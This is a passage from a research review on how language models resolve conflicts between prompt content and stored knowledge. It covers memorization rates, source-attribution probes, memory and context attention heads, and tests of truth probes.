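A model can also have a near-zero memory rate when its weights store the facts well. With the standard question, Qwen3-14B gave the true capital in 0.0 percent of conflict prompts. When Fouilhé and colleagues replaced the question with the unfinished sentence "The capital of Poland is", the rate rose to 71.0 percent, and with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" it rose to 95.0 percent. The false statement earlier in the prompt was the same in all three versions.

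That difference of 95 points is the largest they found when they tried five wordings on all 31 models with no filler text. Their abstract gives a maximum of 80 points, which appears to come from a smaller test on the Pythia models alone. In that test, changing the wording shifted the rate of in-context answers by 80 points or more. The GPT-2 models were much less sensitive, with differences of 6.6 to 16.4 points. For most of the newer models, then, a memory rate measured with one wording depends as much on the wording as on the model.

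Negating the false statement tests whether a model that answers "London" has used the claim or just copied a word. Fouilhé and colleagues inserted "not", so that the prompt read "The capital of Poland is not London". In Pythia-12B, the share of prompts where the model favoured the false city over the true one fell from 51 to 9 percent. In Pythia-160M, the smallest model, it stayed about the same, at 96 and 97 percent, so that model was drawing its answers from the prompt without understanding the statement. Repetition also had a large effect. When the prompt had no filler and stated the false capital twice instead of once, every Pythia model favoured it in 85 to 97 percent of cases.

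The coherent passages that made all 31 models more likely to give the false answer were both longer and more persuasive than the one-line claims. To test length separately, the researchers inserted 128 tokens about plant cells between the false statement and the question. In Pythia-2.8B, this irrelevant text raised the share of answers that matched the false statement from 29 to 93 percent. When the plant text came before the false statement instead, the share was about 41 percent.

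Outside the Pythia family, the plant text had no consistent effect. It raised the rate by 22.8 points in one Ministral-3 model and lowered it by 38.8 points in another. The content of the added text also mattered. In Pythia-12B, the plant text raised the rate from 51 to 62 percent, while a similar length of true statements about other countries' capitals lowered it to 31 percent. A study that compares a long, persuasive passage with a one-line claim therefore needs a control passage as long as the persuasive one, and needs to run it on every model, because a correction measured on one model may have the wrong sign for another.

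How often a name appears in the training text also affects the answer. Yu and colleagues counted names in the Pile, the dataset used to train the Pythia models. When the prompt gave a false capital, the models kept to the true one more often for countries that appear often in the Pile. They were also less likely to adopt a false capital with a common name, such as Beijing, than one with a rare name, such as Palikir.

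The replication estimated country frequency from a general list of word frequencies instead of training data, and confirmed its effect in 17 of the 31 models. In Pythia-2.8B, the memory rate rose from 18 percent for the rarest tenth of countries to 80 percent for the most common tenth. In Qwen3-32B, it was 11 percent for the rarest tenth and 9 percent for the most common. Qwen3-14B also showed no effect, but its memory rate was below 3 percent in every group, too low to show much of one. The low rate can't be the whole explanation, because the version of this model without post-training (the finetuning that follows pretraining) kept about a quarter of the true capitals and showed no effect either. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that models trained on far more text may store even rare countries securely. In small models, missing knowledge may again explain some of the frequency effect, since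 they are least likely to have stored the capitals of rarely mentioned countries.

Post-training also changes the memory rate, but not in a consistent direction. On capitals, it lowered the rate by an average of 10 points in the Qwen3 models and raised it by 41 in the Ministral-3 models trained to follow instructions.

### Why earlier studies disagreed

Longpre and colleagues found that question-answering models often ignored the prompt, even though they had been finetuned to answer from a passage. The researchers replaced the answer in the passage with another name of the same type. In one example, the passage says the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, but the model still answers that it fought Germany.

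Much of this memory came from the finetuning. The memorization ratio was 29.5 percent for questions used in finetuning, 27.1 percent for new questions whose answers had appeared there, and 1.5 percent for new questions whose answers had not. The last figure may be low partly because the model had never stored some of those answers. Longpre and colleagues kept questions that a model answered correctly with the original passage in the prompt, which is evidence that it could read the passage but not that it had stored the answer. *DisentQA* (Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2023) later reported closed-book accuracy of 9.8 percent on questions with new answers from the same collection, using an 11-billion-weight model of the same type.

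Longpre and colleagues also found that a model relied less on memory when they finetuned it with passages that always contained the answer. In *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022), models that received many passages per question during training had ratios below 3.6 percent on the same question collection and below 8.5 percent on TriviaQA.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion with general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and GPT-4. They asked each question closed-book and had the model write a short background passage supporting its answer. They then chose a different answer and had ChatGPT write a fluent passage supporting it. When the prompt contained two passages for the new answer and none for the old one, the memorization ratio was 3.7 percent for ChatGPT and 8.9 percent for GPT-4.

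They also tested passages made by swapping names, as Longpre and colleagues had done, and the models often kept their original answers. One such passage calls London the capital of the USA and places the Washington Monument there. The remaining details still point to Washington, so a model may detect the inconsistency or simply complete the more familiar association. Because the same models were given both kinds of passage, the comparison is good evidence that incoherent passages explain part of the disagreement. Finetuning probably explains another part.

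Xie and colleagues may have counted some guesses as stored answers. They discarded questions where the model replied "unknown" but kept wrong answers, reasoning that these are stored too. Wrong answers made up 44.4 percent of ChatGPT's replies on PopQA, a set of questions about subjects of varying fame. To confirm that an answer was firmly stored, they put the model's own background passage in the prompt and checked that it gave the same answer. A guess would usually pass this test, since a model that follows passages will also follow one it made up. Some of the model's apparent tendency to change stored answers may therefore come from guesses, which are easier to change.

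When the prompt contained one passage supporting each answer, the models kept their original answers much more often, 65.4 percent of the time for GPT-4. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias. But the original answer was now also in the prompt, so a model that gave it could have drawn on either the weights or the prompt. The order of the passages also had a large effect on some models. Llama2-7B kept its original answer 33.3 percent of the time when the supporting passage came first and 82.8 percent when it came second, while GPT-4's rate hardly changed.

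Jeripity Venkata (*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, 2026) argues that earlier studies disagreed because they put models in different situations. In some, the model sees only a contradicting document. In others, it has already committed to an answer, or the instructions tell it which source to use. The study tested all three situations with 450 PopQA questions and one-sentence false documents, such as a claim that David Nutter directed the film *Supercock*. The table gives the percentage of questions where each model adopted the document's answer.

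| Model | Document alone | After giving its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge | Closed-book accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 6.1 | 62.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 7.6 | 52.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 11.8 | 46.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 50.6 | 49.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 70.8 | 39.6 |

In the test with instructions, which used 100 of the questions, all five models followed the document about 100 percent of the time when told to rely only on it, so for most of them the instruction had by far the largest effect. DeepSeek's figure was low after it gave its own answer partly because it hedged, since about a quarter of its replies in that condition matched neither answer.

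For the commitment test, Jeripity Venkata placed the model's closed-book answer in an earlier turn of the conversation. Reminding GPT-5.5 of its answer within a single message had almost no effect, leaving the rate at 98.2 percent, and Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference to the structure of the conversation. But the multi-turn version also contained the words "New source disagrees", which may have made the model less likely to accept the document's answer. As with Xie and colleagues' paired passages, the model's original answer was also in the prompt, so the model could have copied it. Copying alone would not explain why GPT-5.5 switched to the document's answer for 94.6 percent of the least-viewed subjects but 71.0 percent of the most-viewed, since its earlier answer was in the prompt every time.

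The study did not restrict its questions to facts the models knew, and closed-book accuracy was between 40 and 62 percent. One model's rates can still be compared across the columns, because changing the prompt does not change what the model has stored. Each rate on its own is harder to interpret because it mixes known and unknown facts. Jeripity Venkata separates the two only for the single-message reminder, where Llama followed the document for 83.0 percent of the questions it had answered wrongly closed-book and 56.6 percent of those it had answered correctly. The pooled figure of 70.0 percent therefore understates how often Llama keeps what it knows. The other four models showed no clear difference between the two groups. The study also did not test its explanation of the gap between Longpre's and Xie's results, because it never varied how coherent the documents were.

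*Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) filtered questions by each model's existing answers. It used questions with two documented answers and kept a question only if the model consistently accepted one answer and rejected the other across several wordings. This left 177 questions for OLMo2-7B and 7,250 for GPT-5.2, so the tests differed greatly between models. The filter also relies on yes-or-no questions, which a model can answer consistently based on how plausible each answer sounds.

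They then gave the models the same passages with different tasks. Contradictions made little difference when the models had to copy out the relevant sentence. When told to ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge, GPT-5.2 gave its original answer 89.2 percent of the time if the passage agreed with it, 33.7 percent if the passage plausibly contradicted it, and 71.8 percent if the contradiction was implausible. When told to use only the passage, GPT-5.2 was about 31 percentage points less accurate with an implausible contradiction than with a passage that agreed with its original answer.

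Differences in both the models and the materials may explain why the 33.7 percent is so much higher than the result for GPT-5.5, which followed the document only 6.1 percent of the time when told to use its own knowledge. Jeripity Venkata used a single false sentence and warned that the document might contain errors, while Sun and colleagues used realistic passages on questions where sources disagree. An instruction to ignore the prompt may work better against a bare assertion than against a good argument.

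Neeman and colleagues trained a model to give two answers to each question, one from the passage and one from memory. The two answers were identical for only 18.5 percent of altered passages, but the memory answers still depended on the passage. They were correct 44.7 percent of the time with an altered passage and 31.1 percent with no passage. The altered passages probably contained hints, such as a mention of the Sistine Chapel in a question about Michelangelo. In one case, changing the passage changed the memory answer to a question about a man on *Keeping Up with the Kardashians* from Scott Disick to Kanye West. In addition, 82 percent of the memory answers given with altered passages had already appeared as answers in the finetuning data. Researchers therefore still need to change the prompt and measure the effect, rather than rely on the model's own label for the source of its answer.

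### Following a source and being right

None of these rates measures truthfulness. In most of the experiments the prompt is false by design, so a model looks truthful if it always answers from memory and gullible if it follows the prompt. *Memory vs. Context?* gives an example in which the prompt is right and the model's memory is wrong. Argentina's men's football team were world champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. A model trained before that final has stored an outdated champion, while a prompt reporting Spain's win is correct.

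An experiment on truthfulness therefore has to vary which source is correct.

| Stored champion | Champion according to the prompt | Always following the prompt | Always keeping to memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina (outdated) | Spain, from a report of the 2026 final | Right | Wrong |
| Spain (true) | Argentina, from an old article | Wrong | Right |
| Argentina (outdated) | France, from a false report | Wrong | Wrong |
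| Spain (true) | Spain | Right | Right |

If a test has equal numbers of questions where only the prompt is correct and questions where only the weights are correct, a model that always favours one source scores 50 percent. A more informative measure is how often the model follows correct prompts minus how often it follows incorrect ones. A model that follows 80 percent of each has a difference of zero, even if its individual answers look sensible. Questions where both sources agree can't show which source the model used, but they help check that it interprets the question correctly.

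A positive difference is not necessarily evidence of truthfulness. In the single-message test, Llama gave up its wrong answers more readily than its right ones, probably because the facts it got right were more firmly stored. Jeripity Venkata chose the documents' answers at random from names of the right type, so when Llama gave up a wrong answer, it almost always adopted another wrong one. If the experiment had paired wrong stored answers with true documents, the same behavior would have produced a high score for truthfulness.

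Grading can also confuse where an answer came from with whether it is true. Sun and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge whether free-text answers matched a reference answer taken from the passage. One passage said toothache can be treated at home and recommended sandpaper and motor oil. A model repeated this, which matched the reference answer of "yes", but the grader marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous. Two human annotators agreed with each other more closely than with the grader (0.90 against 0.79 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement). For tests of source, it is safer to compare the text with both expected answers or to use multiple-choice questions.

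Following the prompt matters most when a stored fact is outdated, but there is some evidence that models are less likely to do so in those cases. In *DYNAMICQA*, Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) compared facts that never change with facts that change over time and facts that people dispute. Training text contains several versions of a changing or disputed fact, so a model may store more than one. They found that these facts were harder to update through the prompt, which *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) notes is counter-intuitive. It was easier to make the models give a false answer about a fact that never changes than an updated answer about one that does.

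The finding is disputed. *Temporal Fact Conflicts in LLMs* (2026) reports that an earlier benchmark, MULAN, found changing facts easier to update than fixed ones. MULAN and DynamicQA chose their facts differently. DynamicQA used the number of Wikipedia edits as a sign that a fact changes, so many of the facts it classed as changing had stayed the same. Both benchmarks tested only models with about 7 billion weights. In the larger models that Jeripity Venkata tested, the number of edits to a subject's Wikidata entry did not predict whether a model would resist the document, but the subject's popularity did. Most of those questions concerned stable facts, such as who directed a film, for which frequent edits are little evidence that the answer has changed.

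Conflict prompts are also harder to interpret when the fact has changed over time. Hossain and colleagues found that some models store both an old and a new office-holder and usually give the old one unless the question contains a date. If a prompt names the new office-holder and the model repeats that name, it may have copied the name from the prompt, or the prompt may have helped it recall a name it had already stored. For such facts, researchers need to ask closed-book questions with and without a date before they can treat the prompt as the only possible source of the newer answer.

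## Detecting the source of an answer from internal activity

Conflict prompts can reveal the source of an answer only when the prompt and the weights disagree, and in ordinary use they often agree. If a model is given an article that was also in its training data and then repeats a fact from it, the fact could have come from the prompt or the weights. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Attribution Blind Spot* that checking the output alone cannot show which. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of the source in the model's activations.

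### A probe trained on conflict prompts

Tighidet and colleagues used four models, with 1.3 to 8 billion weights, and facts from ParaRel, the collection of templates behind PRISM. In the closed-book test, they specified the type of answer in the prompt, because "Napoleon passed away in" could be completed with a place or a year. They ranked other answers of the same type by the probability the model assigned them and built conflict prompts from the three least probable, since a model that repeats one of these is unlikely to be recalling it. They also dropped facts whose answer resembles the subject's name, such as Croatia's official language, Croatian.

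The researchers kept false closed-book answers because they were studying source rather than truth. This also reduces a confound. The planted statements are nearly all false, so if every answer from memory were true, a probe that detected only truth could appear to detect source. Including false answers from memory weakens the correlation between truth and source, though answers from memory may still be true more often than the planted statements.

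For each conflict prompt, the researchers recorded whether the model gave the planted answer or its own, and discarded replies that gave neither. They trained linear probes to predict which of the two the model gave, using activations from single attention or MLP blocks at the planted answer, the subject in the question, or the relation in the question (such as "is a citizen of"). They tested each probe on a group of relations absent from its training data, with equal numbers of answers from each source, so guessing would score 50 percent.

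The best probe scored 87 percent, at the relation in layer 15 of Pythia-1.4B. Small differences between layers or models mean little, because the scores depended on which prompts the researchers randomly discarded to balance the two classes. Across different random choices, the standard deviation of the scores was up to 11 points.

As a control, the researchers trained probes on the first token of the prompt, and these scored about 50 percent. This is good evidence that the procedure doesn't produce high scores by itself. But at the first token, the model has read at most part of the subject's name, so the control doesn't test whether a probe could predict the label from the full name alone.

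The probes also worked at the planted answer. At that point the model has processed "Elvis Presley is a citizen of Japan" but not the question, so its activations can only contain something that predicts which source it will use. One possible predictor is how familiar the subject is. In all four models, subjects were more frequent in the Pile when the model kept its own answer than when it followed the prompt.

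### The source, or the outcome of a conflict?

Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, object that training a probe on conflicts between the prompt and the model's memory confuses the source of an answer with how the model resolved the conflict. In the experiment by Tighidet and colleagues, a probe could do well by detecting how strong the conflict is, or which of the two answers the model is closer to giving. A probe that detected only the presence of a conflict would score 50 percent, because every prompt contains one.

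A probe on a model's later layers could realistically be measuring the gap between two rival answers, which doesn't exist when the prompt and the weights agree. *Memory vs. Context?* measured the log-probabilities of the true capital and the false one planted in the prompt after each layer. In every model family, the two separated clearly only in the second half of the network. Tighidet and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment doesn't cover prompts that agree with the model's memory or are unrelated to it.

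In *That's Deprecated!*, Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on questions about capitals and Olympic winners, then tested it on programming tasks, where the prompt might say that a function the model normally uses is deprecated. At the best layer of their largest model, the probe predicted whether the answer followed the prompt or the model's memory with 80.65 percent accuracy. They report this as detecting conflicts, which they say is possible in large enough models, but all their prompts contained a conflict and the labels recorded which source the answer followed.

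Accuracy in most layers was close to 50 percent, although probes did well when the researchers trained and tested them on the same kind of task. The probes probably relied partly on task-specific features. The programming test is also hard because the label depends on the finished program, while the probe reads only the first generated token.

### AttriWiki, a training set without conflicts

To avoid conflicts, Brink and colleagues try to give the model only one possible source at a time. Their procedure, AttriWiki, starts from 20,000 Wikipedia pages. For example, it could use a passage about the Battle of Evesham in 1265 that mentions King Henry III.

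1. GPT-4o-mini selects up to three names from the passage, leaving out numbers and dates.
2. The model under study tries to supply each name without seeing it. It answers a direct question, completes a dialogue in which one speaker has forgotten the name, and continues the original passage from just before the name. If it succeeds even once, the name counts as known.
3. If the model knows the name, GPT-4o-mini removes every mention of it from the passage, so the model has to recall it.
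4. If the model doesn't know the name, it stays in the passage, and GPT-4o-mini removes a different one. Otherwise, signs of editing could reveal the label.
5. GPT-4o-mini adds an unfinished sentence that calls for the name, and the researchers record the model's activations as it completes the sentence. They label the source parametric if they removed the name and contextual if they left it visible.

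The recall test is deliberately lenient because a name the model knew would stay visible if it were labelled unknown, and the model could then use either source. The drawback is that one lucky guess is enough to label a name "known".

The procedure produced between 24,000 and 27,000 examples for each of three models with 7 to 8 billion weights. The researchers kept all examples from the same article together, in either the training set or the test set. They report macro-F1, which combines precision and recall into a score for each label and then averages the two scores. Random guessing would score about 0.5.

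| Classifier | What it reads | Macro-F1 in the three models |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | The passage | 0.652 to 0.675 |
| Text embeddings from another model | The passage | 0.648 to 0.667 |
| Linear probe, final layer | First generated token | 0.835 to 0.844 |
| Linear probe, weighted mix of layers | First generated token | 0.912 to 0.922 |
| Linear probe, weighted mix of layers | Last token of the name | 0.935 to 0.958 |
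| Small neural network, weighted mix of layers | Last token of the name | 0.949 to 0.961 |

The text-only baselines show that some of the labels can be predicted from wording alone. Passages with the contextual label more often contained words such as "towns" and "born in", while the others had broader terms such as "countries". The gap between 0.67 and 0.92 is good evidence that the probes use more than these cues, though the gap may be somewhat too large because the embedding classifier read only the first 128 tokens of each text. More importantly, neither baseline has access to the information stored in the model under study.

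Probes score highest at the last token of the name, but these scores are the least informative because a probe can succeed there by detecting that the name is repeated. Every contextual example mentions the name earlier in the prompt, and the researchers removed that earlier mention from the parametric examples. The first generated token is a better test, though it doesn't fully avoid the problem.

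### Is the probe reading familiarity?

AttriWiki contains only two of the four possible combinations of a known or unknown name with a removed or visible one.

| | Name removed | Name visible |
|---|---|---|
| Model knows the name | Parametric examples | Missing |
| Model doesn't know the name | Missing | Contextual examples |

A probe that detected only whether the model knows the name would get every label right, and activations probably do contain that information. Yu and colleagues, in their work on the attribution blind spot, compared a model's activations with and without a Wikipedia passage in the prompt, and used the difference to predict whether the passage was in the training data. The AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.95 across nine models. They stress that this detects exposure in training, not which source the model used. The result may not even show exposure, because the familiar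 passages dated from before March 2017 and the others from after February 2018, and the signal collapsed on a second benchmark.

Brink and colleagues tested their probe on two other question sets without retraining it. In SQuAD, the prompt includes a paragraph that contains the answer, and they excluded questions the model could answer without it. The probe labelled 91.8 to 99.6 percent of these answers contextual. WebQuestions has no paragraphs, and the probe labelled 95.5 to 99.6 percent of its answers parametric. These results are weaker evidence than they seem, because each set has only one correct label, and a probe could score 100 percent on both by detecting whether the prompt contains a paragraph.

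The SQuAD questions that the models could answer without a paragraph provide better evidence. When the researchers paired these questions with random paragraphs, the probe labelled 92 percent of the answers parametric. When they used the original paragraphs, it labelled 87.1 percent contextual. Neither the presence of a paragraph nor the models' familiarity with the facts can explain this change, because the models had a paragraph and knew the facts in both cases.

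The probe's success could still come from the answer's presence in the prompt. Brink and colleagues take the 87.1 percent as evidence that the model prefers the paragraph when both sources are available, but the only evidence that it used the paragraph is the probe's own label. To test whether the answer's presence affects the probe, they put the right answer into an unrelated paragraph. The linear probe's accuracy fell to 0.724, and the neural network's fell to 0.541, close to guessing. Some of the apparent errors may be correct labels, because a model can copy a name from an irrelevant paragraph. Still, the answer's presence probably accounts for part of the probe's success.

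The AttriWiki probe also transferred to conflict prompts, where it scored 0.771 to 0.806, compared with 0.640 to 0.757 for the probe of Tighidet and colleagues. Every conflict prompt contains the planted answer, so the answer's presence can't explain the result, though how familiar the subject is might. The AttriWiki probe also has an advantage in this comparison because it combines all layers and reads the model's activity after the answer has started. On facts about companies and products, it did worse than the older probe in Qwen2.5-7B and scored only 0.369 in Mistral-7B.

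A decisive test would compare two prompts with the same answer, a name the model already knows. One prompt would omit the name, so the model would have to recall it, and the other would include it, so the model could copy it. If the probe distinguished the two cases, neither the name's familiarity nor a conflict between the prompt and the model's memory could explain the result. However, the model might still recall a name that appears in the prompt. To check whether it copied, researchers could block its attention to the name and see whether the answer becomes less probable.

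Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) came close to this in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts that stated both a country's true capital, which the model could already name, and a false one. The model chose the true capital 97.6 percent of the time. By blocking attention to different parts of the prompt, they found that the model copied the capital from the true statement. When the prompt contained only the false statement, the model instead recalled the true capital from the country's name. So a model, at least one this small, may copy a fact from the prompt even when it has stored that fact. But the prompts still contained a false statement, and the experiment did not test a probe.

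*Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (Minder, Du and colleagues, 2024) compared prompts that differed only in whether they told the model to follow or ignore the context. The prompts stated that Paris is in England and asked where Paris is. Three models finetuned on this task gave the right answer under both instructions in 85 to 95 percent of cases. In each model, the researchers found a single direction in one layer's activations that controlled which source the model followed. The direction also worked in versions of the models without this finetuning. Familiarity with the subject can't explain this, because the subject is the same under both instructions. But the context always contradicts the model's memory, so the direction may control how the model resolves conflicts between the two.

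### Memory heads and context heads

Each attention step has several heads that work in parallel, each selecting information from earlier tokens in a different way. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads in total. Jin and colleagues found that some heads in the later layers, which they called memory heads, mainly promoted the remembered answer, while others, which they called context heads, mainly promoted the answer in the prompt. Across eight models, removing context heads raised the average share of answers based on memory from 49.7 to 93.7 percent. Removing memory heads raised the average share based on the prompt from 50.3 to 88.8 percent.

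In *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025) identified similar groups of heads by comparing cases where a model takes a false answer from a passage with cases where it answers correctly without a passage. They estimated how much each head contributed to the answer and selected the 100 with the largest difference in each direction. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, removing 20 heads of the relevant kind lowered performance by 14 to 64 percent, depending on the test, while removing random heads had almost no effect. The heads found with one question set also mattered on another.

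This is strong evidence that the heads affect answers, but weaker evidence that they belong to one source. Only one of the two situations includes a passage, and some of the heads that the study assigns to the context process instructions rather than retrieve the answer. The cases without a passage also include only correct answers, so the selection does not separate source from truth.

A head's role can also change with the prompt. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, switched off single heads in a Gemma model and measured how this changed the probability of a false capital stated in the prompt. They picked the four heads whose removal raised this probability most when the false statement was one sentence long. When they replaced the sentence with a coherent passage making the same claim, removing two of the four lowered the probability instead. For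 one of these heads, the effect went from a rise of 0.13 to a fall of 0.17. Li and colleagues call all four "context heads", although a head whose removal makes the prompt's answer more likely would seem to promote the answer from memory.

Four heads in one model are a small sample, and replacing a single sentence with a persuasive paragraph is more than a slight change. But the pattern across the model's 26 attention blocks is similar. Only six blocks, when switched off, raised the probability of the remembered answer in all three conditions: no conflict, a one-sentence conflict and a coherent passage.

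The effects of removing individual heads also did not add up. With the coherent passage, removing the single most useful head raised the probability of the true capital from 0.03 to 0.12, and removing the top three raised it to 0.24, but removing the top ten raised it to only 0.14. Li and colleagues suggest that removing one head can change what another does, because heads respond to the output of earlier layers. They also prove that ordinary training of a simplified two-layer model can produce a head that both recalls facts and copies from the prompt.

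*Memory vs. Context?* concludes that intervening on a single head, as Yu, Merullo and Pavlick did in Pythia-1.4B, may not steer a model reliably. Activity in a "memory head" is likewise poor evidence that an answer came from memory, unless the head has kept that role across different kinds of prompt. Selecting heads for consistency seems to help. Li and colleagues chose heads that had the desired effect in every condition, recorded the heads' outputs in a first run, and used scaled copies of those outputs to steer a second run. When the prompt contained a coherent false passage, this raised the Gemma model's average accuracy on six kinds of fact from 0.2 to 73.4 percent.

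### Does the right source give the right answer?

Brink and colleagues tested whether models make more errors when they use the wrong source. For some SQuAD questions, the model had memorized the answer but the paragraph was irrelevant. For others, only the paragraph contained the answer. The probe was used to classify which source the model had used. When the model needed its memory, the error rate was up to about 70 percent higher if the probe indicated the paragraph than if it indicated memory. When the model needed the paragraph, the error rate was about 30 percent higher if the probe indicated memory. These are relative increases, so a 70 percent rise would take an error rate from 20 to 34 percent.

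These increases are surprisingly small. An answer that came from a random paragraph should almost always be wrong. If so, a 70 percent increase would imply that the model also failed on nearly 60 percent of the questions where it used its memory, although it had answered all of them correctly without a paragraph. More likely, the model recalled some of the answers that the probe attributed to the paragraph. Strict grading may also have contributed, because the grader could reject "smaller" when the reference answer was "smaller houses".

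Many answers were wrong even when the probe indicated the right source. For example, a model can misread an accurate paragraph or recall a stored falsehood.

Some detectors of "hallucination" measure whether an answer agrees with the prompt, not whether it is true. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) studied answers that contradicted or went beyond an accurate passage in the prompt. In a Llama 2 model, the later MLP blocks contributed more to these answers than to faithful ones, and 1,006 of 1,024 attention heads showed less use of the passage. Further analysis suggested that the model more often lost information its heads had retrieved than failed to attend to it. These measurements help detect when a model departs from a passage, but an answer that goes beyond the passage can still be true.

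Even a perfect source detector would not show whether an answer is true. If a model recalled both "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris is the capital of Italy", the detector should give them the same label.

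## Testing truth probes with fictional and invented statements

Unlike a source detector, a truth probe should give true and false claims different labels even if the model recalls them all from its weights. Researchers train truth probes on activations from statements they have labelled true or false. But in most collections, the true statements are also more familiar or probable, so a probe can score well without detecting truth.

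### How researchers train a truth probe

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on 6,084 short statements about six subjects, including animals, cities and chemical elements. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) describes the general procedure. Researchers run each statement through a model and save the activation vector at the end, because only the final tokens can carry information about the whole statement. They train a classifier on these vectors to output a number near 1 for true statements and near 0 for false ones. Azaria and Mitchell used a small neural network as the classifier. They trained it on five subjects and tested it on the sixth, to check that it had not learned something specific to one subject.

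Collin Burns and colleagues published a method that needs no labels. It takes pairs of statements with opposite truth values and searches for a direction in the activations along which the two statements in each pair are far apart.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used labels and a simpler, linear probe, σ(**w**·**h** + *b*). The usual way to find **w** is to adjust it until the probe fits the examples. Marks and Tegmark instead subtract the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones:

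**θ** = **μ**(true) − **μ**(false), *p* = σ(**θ**·**h**)

Marks and Tegmark centre the activations by subtracting their overall average, so *b* is zero. Suppose an activation vector had only two numbers, with an average of (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 1) for false ones. Then **θ** is (2, 0), and the second number has no effect. A new statement at (2.5, 4) becomes (0.5, 3) after centring, which gives **θ**·**h** = 1 and *p* = 0.73. When the test statements come from the same collection as the training statements, they use **θ**ᵀΣ⁻¹**h** instead, where Σ describes how the activations vary within each class. This reduces interference from features that vary for reasons other than truth.

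### When truth and probability coincide

A detector of word association can match a truth detector on simple statements. The table shows what each would output.

| Statement | Truth detector | Association detector |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | True | True |
| Paris is in Japan | False | False |
| Paris is not in France | False | True |
| Paris is not in Japan | True | False |

On the first two statements, both detectors are always right. On the negated statements, the association detector is always wrong.

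In real test sets, the truth of a statement can also correlate strongly with the probability a model assigns to it. Marks and Tegmark measured this correlation using log-probabilities from LLaMA-2-70B. It was 0.85 for statements about the locations of cities and 0.95 for Spanish-English translations. For negated versions of these statements, it was −0.63 and −0.89, because the model still assigns "France" a higher probability than any other country after "The city of Paris is not in".

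Familiarity is a related but separate confound. A sentence about a town absent from the model's training data is unfamiliar even if its wording is ordinary. Researchers use several controls to separate truth from these and other features.

| Control | Rival explanation it tests | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Negated statements | The probe detects associated words | A probe trained on negations may learn a special rule for "not" |
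| Probable falsehoods, such as common misconceptions | The probe detects probable text | The model may have stored the misconception as true |
| New topics | The probe uses a cue specific to one topic | Familiarity can be a cue in every topic |
| Shuffled labels | The probe is flexible enough to fit any labels | Which real feature the probe detects |
| Text-only baseline | The wording alone reveals the label | Familiarity, which depends on what the model has stored |

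### Negation and probable text

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes for LLaMA-30B, using activations from three layers, and tested them on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of these statements were true, so guessing would score about 50 percent.

| Test | Accuracy on scientific facts | Accuracy on companies |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative statements | 81.0–82.6% | 72.2–76.6% |
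| Negated statements, with no negated set in training | 37.3–40.8% | 43.1–55.5% |
| Negated statements, after training on the affirmative versions and on negations from the other subject | 52.6–60.1% | 56.7–62.9% |

Five of the six probes in the middle row did worse than chance. A probe that ignored "not" would score about 17 to 19 percent on the negated facts, so ignoring the word can explain only part of the failure. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training statements but not in slightly different ones.

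The information may still be in the activations even if these probes missed it. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained new probes on negated statements. These separated true from false about as well as probes for the original wording did, so the researchers attribute the earlier failure to the probes. *Truth is Universal* (2024) also responds to the negation result. Its classifier uses one direction for truth and another for polarity (whether the statement is affirmative or negated), and it sorted simple statements with 94 percent accuracy. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that transfer to negated statements depends more on the model than on the probe. However, its test counts any AUROC above 0.5 as successful transfer, which is a lenient standard.

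Marks and Tegmark found that in LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements of the form "*x* is larger than *y*" separated in the opposite direction from those of the form "*x* is smaller than *y*", but in the larger 70B model both separated in the same direction. In both models, probes trained on both kinds of comparison labelled Spanish translations as true or false with more than 95 percent accuracy, so a cue specific to numbers can't explain that accuracy.

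Marks and Tegmark tested whether truth probes only detect probable text. They collected 10,000 pieces of text that state no facts, each ending in either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely, and trained probes to tell the two endings apart. These probes did well on Spanish translations, where true statements are also probable, but worse than chance on some sets where true statements are improbable. The truth probes transferred better, which is good evidence that they detect more than probable text.

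Marks and Tegmark's intervention experiment is less decisive. They added a probe's direction to the activations for false translations and measured how far the model moved towards labelling them "TRUE". On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labelled true ones. In LLaMA-2-13B, the direction from affirmative and negated city statements scored 0.85, and the direction from the text that states no facts scored 0.70. Truth and probability almost coincide on the translations, so this test could hardly separate them. Marks and Tegmark also acknowledge that their simple, uncontroversial statements can't distinguish "true" from "commonly believed".

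### Adding statements that are neither true nor false

A probe trained only on true and false statements has to place every statement between those two classes, even one about a city that does not exist. A score of 0.5 could then mean that the model has no information or that the probe is no good. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, therefore add a third class. If *K* is the information a model has stored, their definitions are:

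- true: *K* supports the statement strongly enough to pass a threshold
- false: *K* supports its negation strongly enough to pass a threshold
- neither: *K* supports neither one strongly enough

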